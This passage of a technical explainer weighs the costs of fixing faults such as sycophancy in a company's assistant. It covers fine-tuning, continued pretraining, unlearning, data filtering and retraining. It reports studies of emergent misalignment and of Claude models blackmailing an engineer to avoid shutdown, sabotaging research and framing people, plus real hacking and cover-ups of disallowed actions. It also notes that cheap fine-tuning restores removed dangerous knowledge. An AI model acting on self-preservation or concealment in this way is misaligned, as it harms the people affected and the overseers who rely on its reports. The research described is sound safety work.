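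In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether such repairs are as fast as they seem. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples appeared to repair the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.

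That study tested one model, mostly on one kind of advice, with eight questions and 50 answers to each, so it doesn't rule out quick repairs in GPT-4o. But it shows that the model may have learned something as superficial as the length of an answer. The company should therefore keep its replies about equally long whether the assistant holds firm or gives way.

Preventing the spread during training is also difficult. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes earlier tests of several defences, including penalising drift and mixing in automatically selected safe examples. None completely prevented the spread while letting the model keep the narrow habit. *In-Training Defenses* reports that even harmless examples can cause emergent misalignment, though much less of it, perhaps because the model forgets some of its earlier training in good conduct.

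### When a good habit does not spread

A correction can also fail to generalise beyond its training examples. Anthropic studied this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

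| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15 percent |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | 3 percent |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 percent |

In the second row, every example showed the model refusing to do something very similar to what the test was designed to elicit, yet the rate fell by only seven points. For the better replies in the next two rows, the researchers added an instruction about ethics while generating the data and removed it before training. The model then learned from replies that included reasons for the choices made.

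Training on dilemmas similar to those in the original test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, even when it almost eliminated misconduct on the test. Such training can be risky because the test may no longer reveal a wider fault that mostly remains. The model trained on advice did better in the audits. Its training examples were very different from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it.

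The change of situation alone doesn't explain the difference in data size, 3 million tokens against 85 million. Claude also rewrote each reply in the advice data to fit a relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this final rewrite, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent, so careful replies were evidently essential.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The documents were not conversations, and the stories did not target the test situations. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In separate experiments, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

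Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from a given set of examples. Before fine-tuning models, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained them on documents about a specification of how they should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if those documents differed.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one company and mostly from its small and medium-sized models. In December 2026, Lindsey described recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including hacking aimed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team now aims, among other things, to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The May experiments show that suitable data can produce wider improvement, but a developer still has to test how far each correction spreads.

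The company can apply the same idea cheaply. Its assistant's replies should explain why 15 percent of 80 is 12, for example by adding 10 percent of 80 to 5 percent of 80. The company could also add conversations in which users ask how to tell a manager that a figure is wrong. At the price used earlier for model-written data, 3 million tokens would cost about $7, plus the cost of any rewriting. It is uncertain whether this would work for sycophancy, so the separate tests should contain neither sums nor advice about managers.

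### What repeated rounds do to the estimate

Suppose that with the company's first adapter, the model keeps its correct answers when users object, but also rejects many true corrections. The company adds more training conversations in which the user is right, and the second adapter passes the first check. In longer conversations, however, the model abandons correct answers after the third objection. Training on longer exchanges fixes that, but with the third adapter, answers to ordinary questions become too short. The fourth adapter, trained with replay, passes every check.

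Each new version has to go through every check again, because one repair can undo another. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they guarded against this by testing all ten faults together and rejecting any method that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

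The table prices one complete round for the company, using $24 an hour for people who read replies.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two adapter runs at different learning rates | $12 |
| People reading 500 replies to the test conversations | $400 |
| 300 simulated conversations, 100 of them read by people | $250 |
| 10,000 short questions on general abilities | $3 |
| One attempt at each of 200 long tasks | $1,500 |
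| Two days of an engineer's time | $2,500 |
| Total | About $4,700 |

The initial data costs $3,000, and checking the original assistant adds about $2,200. Each round after the first needs 500 new test conversations, at $2,000, and $800 for people to read the new training examples. If the company ran every check in all four rounds, the total would be about $32,000. Stopping each round at the first failure would reduce the total to about $27,000, nine times the $3,000 first estimated for data and one adapter. The eight adapter runs account for $48 of that $27,000, or perhaps $100 with replay.

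Some of these costs depend on the product. An assistant that never carries out long tasks doesn't need the $1,500 test. With reinforcement learning instead of an adapter, each training run would cost $230 to $2,100, so repeated training would add noticeably to the total.

AI agents can take over some of the repetition. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also used an automated system to reduce sycophancy and other faults by fine-tuning. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not including the chips for training and testing. A larger experiment used 12 agents for a week on Qwen2.5-72B, a model about the size of the company's assistant. At the same rate, those agents would cost about $8,000.

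These agents still need good tests, and people have to watch for cheating. The experiments did not show whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the company would have to repeat its checks after any major later training.

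## Continued pretraining and retraining from scratch

Fine-tuning may not fix faults that come from what a model learned, or never learned, in pretraining. For example, the model may have learned almost no Thai, or it may have picked up a bad habit from the training text. It may also have learned something its developer would rather it hadn't, such as how to make a virus more infectious. The developer can continue pretraining on new text or retrain from scratch on a different collection of text. Retraining from scratch can easily cost hundreds of times as much.

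### How continued pretraining works

In continued pretraining, the model trains on whole documents, and the loss is computed on every token, as in the original run. The developer loads the existing weights, raises the learning rate and lowers it again towards the end. Raising the rate can cause problems because pretraining normally finishes at a low one. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ended their original runs at a tenth of the peak rate. They also tested avoiding the problem by starting from a copy of the weights saved before the final reduction.

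Training on new text can make the model forget what it learned from old text, so developers often use replay here too. In one of Liew and Kato's mixtures, a quarter of the tokens came from the original collection, which increases the computation by a third for a fixed amount of new text.

The developer also has to choose which weights to start from. Training the base model further means repeating post-training afterwards, while training the finished assistant on raw text can damage its ability to follow instructions.

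### New languages for BLOOM

BLOOM's pretraining covered 46 languages, but not Russian, German or Korean. In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) tried to add these three and five other languages to smaller versions of BLOOM, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. For most languages they used 100,000 samples of web text. Each run had 25,000 steps of eight 1,024-token passages, or about 205 million tokens in all.

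Yong and colleagues compared continued pretraining of the whole model with adapters trained on the same text. Continued pretraining gave the best test results for the smallest model, but adapters did better above 3 billion parameters. Continued pretraining had the lower loss on Russian text, yet the larger models trained this way did worse on Russian tasks, so the adapters' advantage did not come from predicting the new language better. The researchers suspect that a large model can fit a small amount of new text without connecting it to what it learned from other languages.

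Adapting the 3-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 or 10,000 samples lowered its scores on some Russian and Turkish tests. Yong and colleagues estimate that a new language needs about 100 million tokens, which is a small fraction of BLOOM's pretraining data but more than many small languages can supply. They had just 30,000 sentences for Guarani, and only the models above 3 billion parameters improved.

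They also tried to teach German to the smallest model in BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM that follows instructions. On a German reasoning test with three possible answers, its median accuracy was initially about 38.5 percent. After they trained adapters for it on raw German text, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, the level of guessing.

Fine-tuning on instructions worked better. When Yong and colleagues added Russian tasks to BLOOMZ's full mixture of tasks and languages, the 7.1-billion-parameter model improved on two Russian tests with its best prompts. Training on the Russian tasks alone barely helped. A developer with a varied instruction dataset may therefore be able to add a language without a separate round of pretraining, at least for answering simple questions, though none of the tests required the model to write in the new language. Yong and colleagues also warn that training on one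 language can make the model forget others, which would make it unusable for translation.

### German medicine and the price of each point

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, ran a much newer test on eight Qwen assistants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on German medical text from a collection of 9.5 billion tokens and saved 18 versions along the way. To recover the ability to follow instructions, they then merged each version with the original assistant using *spherical interpolation*:

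W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) ÷ sin Ω] × W_original + [sin(tΩ) ÷ sin Ω] × W_medical

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets how far the result moves towards the medical version. The merged models showed no severe forgetting on general benchmarks.

The models learned the style of medical answers faster than they learned medicine. An AI judge compared their written answers with those of the original assistants, and the resulting preference score reached 90 percent of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took a median of 3.5 billion tokens to reach the same point. With so few models, the difference could still be chance (p = 0.06), but separate scores for style and factual accuracy improved in the same order. A developer who stops training when the answers sound right may therefore stop while medical accuracy is still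 improving.

Larger models needed far more compute for each percentage point of preference gain. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gain per 10²⁰ FLOP fell from 63 percentage points for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 46 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter model ended slightly below its starting point.

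Most of the fall in gain per FLOP across the Qwen2.5 family follows from the 6ND rule. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each training token takes about 14 times as much computing. Since the gain per FLOP fell roughly 13-fold, both models must have gained about the same from the text. The larger model was also better in absolute terms after training. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's preference score against a 14-billion-parameter model without this training from 0.26 to 0.46, close to equal.

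The next table applies these token counts to the company's 70-billion-parameter assistant, without replay.

| Change | Tokens | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language, as in BLOOM+1 | 205 million | 60 | $180 |
| New field, to 90 percent of the accuracy gain | 3.5 billion | 1,030 | $3,000 |
| New field, whole medical collection | 9.5 billion | 2,800 | $8,300 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.4 trillion | 410,000 | $1.2 million |

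Nobody in either study trained a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the token counts are rough guides at best.

A developer may not need to change a model's weights to supply facts that a search engine can find. Doll and colleagues cite research in which giving a model passages from medical sources made its answers more accurate, and they doubt that continued pretraining alone is the best tool when factual precision matters most. Searching adds tokens to the prompt for every answer, but the developer can update a document in minutes. Continued pretraining makes more sense when the model can't understand the documents it finds, or when everything it has to do depends on the missing knowledge.

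### Why long training makes a model harder to change

Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra training makes them better for their size. It may also make them harder to change later.

Liew and Kato ran more than 450 experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They varied D₁, the number of tokens in the original pretraining, and D₂, the number in the later training, which used code, mathematics or an enlarged model. This formula fitted the final loss best:

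L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other constants are positive. A larger D₁ gives the later training a better start, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less.

Suppose, for illustration, that α₂ is 0.2 and α₃ is 0.005. Doubling the new text then removes about 5 percent of the reducible loss if the model originally trained on 100 billion tokens, but 3.4 percent if it trained on 10 trillion. The pattern held when old text made up a quarter of the mix.

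The formula implies that with enough new text, a model with less original training would eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this in very long runs and found no clear evidence. Their results show diminishing returns, but they don't show that long pretraining ruins a model for later use.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored about 2 percent lower on several standard tests and up to 3 percent lower on one instruction-following test.

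To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Past a certain point, this growing fragility outweighed the improvement in the base model. A lower learning rate limited the damage, but could leave the model worse at the new task.

The token counts for the LLaMA family are fairly reassuring about this problem, although its small models seem likely to have it because Touvron and colleagues deliberately trained them for a long time.

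| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Harm to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 6.7 billion parameters | 150 | Not tested |
| OLMo, 7 billion, at 3 trillion tokens | About 430 | None found |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | About 1,900 | Not tested |
| OLMo, 1 billion, beyond 2.5 trillion tokens | About 2,500 | Found |

The smallest LLaMA was trained on fewer tokens per parameter than a model in which Springer and colleagues found no harm. Meta's later Llama 3 8B is closer to the range where they did find harm, if tokens per parameter is the right measure, which nobody has established. Shen and colleagues also found, in chess experiments, that more pretraining made reinforcement learning work better. This result and the harm Springer and colleagues found could both be right if the benefit reverses only after extremely long training, or if reinforcement learning disturbs the weights less than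 supervised fine-tuning does.

A developer who fine-tunes a small, long-trained model should therefore try a low learning rate, among others, and closely monitor the model's old abilities. If earlier versions of the base model are available, fine-tuning one of them for comparison takes little compute. The company's assistant was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so this effect poses little risk to it.

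### Removing knowledge

Removing information from a model is harder to define than adding it. A model that refuses to discuss a subject may still contain information about it, and even a model trained on no text about the subject may produce some correct answers from related facts.

Researchers define success by asking what the model would be like if the unwanted data had never been there. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) states this formally. Let D be the full training collection, D_f the part to forget and D_r the rest. If 𝒜 is the training procedure, then

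original weights = 𝒜(D)

weights after exact unlearning = 𝒜(D_r)

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is the standard for judging other methods, because that data had no influence on the new model's weights. Anything the retrained model can still do on the subject comes from text the developer meant to keep. If another method leaves a model scoring well below the retrained one on that subject, it has removed too much.

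Methods that use less compute than retraining start from the original weights. They typically train the model to do badly on the data to be forgotten (D_f), with a second term in the loss to preserve its performance on the data to be retained (D_r). The "forgotten" information can evidently remain in the weights, since *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that fine-tuning on a small amount of data can restore it, even when that data is only loosely related to it.

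After unlearning, a model can score more like one retrained without the data while becoming less like it internally. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 234 models that process both images and text, after six unlearning methods. Among those that still did well on the retained material, 78 percent had moved closer to the retrained model's scores, but in 94 percent the internal activations had moved further away from the retrained model's.

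Editing the weights may be enough to correct a single wrong fact. Lighter methods can also be enough to remove knowledge when the developer keeps the weights private, because customers then can't fine-tune the knowledge back in and the developer can filter questions and answers. Once the weights are public, anyone with a few chips can try to restore what was removed.

### Filtering the text before pretraining

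O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing dangerous text before pretraining gives more lasting protection. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full dataset for one model and removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon for the others.

A keyword search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. More than 90 percent of documents were not flagged. In the simplest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main collection. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents used in the last stage of pretraining and kept the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number removed from that stage.

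The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, but roughly as well on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the subject with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by post-training methods. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened the best of those methods, *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. The Wikipedia training had no such effect on the filtered models.

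Circuit breaking stopped a model from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, which filtering did not do, so the two methods work well together. However, no combination withstood fine-tuning and helpful passages in the prompt at the same time. Each fine-tuning attack took only about 34 chip-hours, so the cost of computing would deter nobody. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good dangerous text would be harder. They tested only multiple-choice knowledge, in fairly weak models without instruction training.

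Running the small reviewing model took an estimated 0.83 percent as much computing as training did. The added cost of chips may be higher, because the whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Pretraining one of the models would take about 16,000 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilisation, so on that basis filtering adds 18 percent. The gap between the two figures is probably due to GPUs sitting idle while keyword searches run on ordinary processors.

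That share falls for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the model's size. At the same rate, filtering the 1.4 trillion tokens needed to retrain the company's assistant would take about 7,300 GPU-hours, or $22,000, which is less than 2 percent of the $1.2 million for retraining. Filtering therefore adds little to the bill of a developer who is about to pretrain anyway, but anyone else would also have to pay for the new pretraining run, which is almost all of the expense.

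### Habits that come from the pretraining text

Filtering pretraining data does not seem to prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic or harmful text before pretraining. After safety training, these teams' models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. The teams suggest that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

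O'Brien and colleagues propose a hypothesis that would explain both results. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. A tendency to be rude, or to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, and a model could pick it up from almost anywhere. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on a large assistant.

If it is right, sycophancy is one of the habits. People flatter one another in novels, emails, reviews and interviews, and no list of keywords would find every example. Removing the examples it did find from the training data might make the model worse at noticing flattery.

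Anthropic's experiments with constitution documents and stories suggest that adding text is more promising than removing it. Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o's toxic persona came from pretraining text, but fine-tuning on a few good examples suppressed most of the misbehaviour linked to it. So the fact that a habit came from pretraining is a poor reason, by itself, to pretrain again.

### Growing a new model from an old one

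A developer who decides to train a new model can try to save money by building it from a smaller existing one, a technique called *warm starting*. Rae and colleagues doubled a model's depth by copying every layer, so that layers 1, 2, 3 became 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. They widened a model by copying parts of its tables of weights and adding a little noise. Then they trained the larger model as usual.

| Growth | Result compared with training from scratch |
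|---|---|
| 4.5 to 9 billion parameters, by adding layers | Same performance with about 40 percent less computing |
| 3 to 7.1 billion, in depth and width | Slightly worse at the end |
| 1.4 to 4.6 billion, in depth and width | Better only early in training |

The 40 percent saving excludes the computing used to train the smaller model. If that model also trained on 300 billion tokens, it took half as much computing as training the larger one from scratch. Training both would then take 110 percent of the computing needed to train the larger model alone, so warm starting is worthwhile only if the smaller model already exists or has a use of its own.

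Later research has found similar limits. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that doubling the size gave the most reliable benefit. Their method shrinks the old weights, fills the new space with zeros and adds noise:

W_large = 0.4 × (W_small padded with zeros) + noise

The enlarged model was worse than the small one at first, but it recovered within a few steps and then learned faster than models grown with a popular method designed to preserve the original model's behaviour. Its advantage over starting from scratch was clearest below 20 tokens per parameter and shrank with longer training. Liew and Kato likewise found that a model grown from a long-trained one soon loses its lead. Many developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter, which may help explain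 Mallik and colleagues' observation that warm starting is still rarely used in production.

Warm starting is also the wrong method for removing knowledge, because the unwanted text helped shape the weights the new model starts from. The new model therefore can't serve as the clean retrained model in the definition of unlearning.

### When the base model changes

If the company trained a new base model, it would have to repeat post-training and all the checks for every behaviour it wants, not only for sycophancy. If post-training took 5.5 percent as much computing as pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, it would add about $66,000 to the $1.2 million.

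In principle, a developer can transfer the old fine-tuning by simple arithmetic:

new assistant = new base + (old assistant − old base)

The bracket contains every change that post-training made to the weights. Adding it takes almost no compute, but the two base models must have the same design, with tables of the same size, and the weights in corresponding places must have similar functions. Two models pretrained separately from random weights would generally fail this second condition, even with the same design and training text.

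Adapters are more likely to transfer between closely related models. Yong and colleagues trained German adapters on the smallest BLOOM and then attached them to BLOOMZ, which has the same design and started from BLOOM's weights. BLOOMZ kept its ability to follow instructions, which adapters trained directly on BLOOMZ had destroyed. The result comes from one small model on one test, but it suggests that after continued pretraining, the company could try its old adapter on the new weights before paying for another. It would still have to run every check.

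Developers can avoid much of this work by keeping the same base model for longer. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built several releases on one base model. Each release after the first then needs only post-training, and the developer can spread the cost of pretraining over all of them. However, any fault that post-training can't remove will carry over from one release to the next.

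### When retraining is worth its price

Retraining is worth considering only after lighter methods have failed a realistic test. It then makes financial sense if

p × k × B > C

where p is the chance that retraining fixes the fault, k is the number of releases that will use the new base model, and B is the benefit per release compared with the best lighter fix. C is the full cost, including post-training and checks.

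For the company, C is at least $1.6 million, which covers $1.5 million for retraining with minimal preliminary experiments, plus filtering and post-training. If the company expects four releases from the new base model, retraining is worthwhile only if the sycophancy left after the best adapter would cost it more than $400,000 per release, even if retraining were certain to work. If the chance of success is 10 percent, that threshold rises to $4 million. The chance is probably low, because much of the sycophancy seems to come from human ratings in post-training. By comparison, four rounds of adapter training and checks cost about $27,000.

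If the adapters all failed and the company suspected the pretraining text, it could test that suspicion by pretraining two 7-billion-parameter models, one with the suspect text and one without, for about $12,000 each, and giving both the same post-training. If they turned out equally sycophantic, there would be little reason to try the same thing at ten times the size. If the model trained without the text were less sycophantic, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee the same result in the larger model, since sycophancy can grow with model size.

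If the company is already planning a new base model for other reasons, C covers only the extra work of changing the text, perhaps $22,000 for filtering plus the small-scale test. Paying for a filtered pretraining run could also be justified if the company wants to publish the weights and has to be confident that the model lacks some dangerous knowledge, because unlearning would be a weak safeguard there. For an assistant that accepts 15 as 15 percent of 80, the company should keep its base model and improve the training examples.
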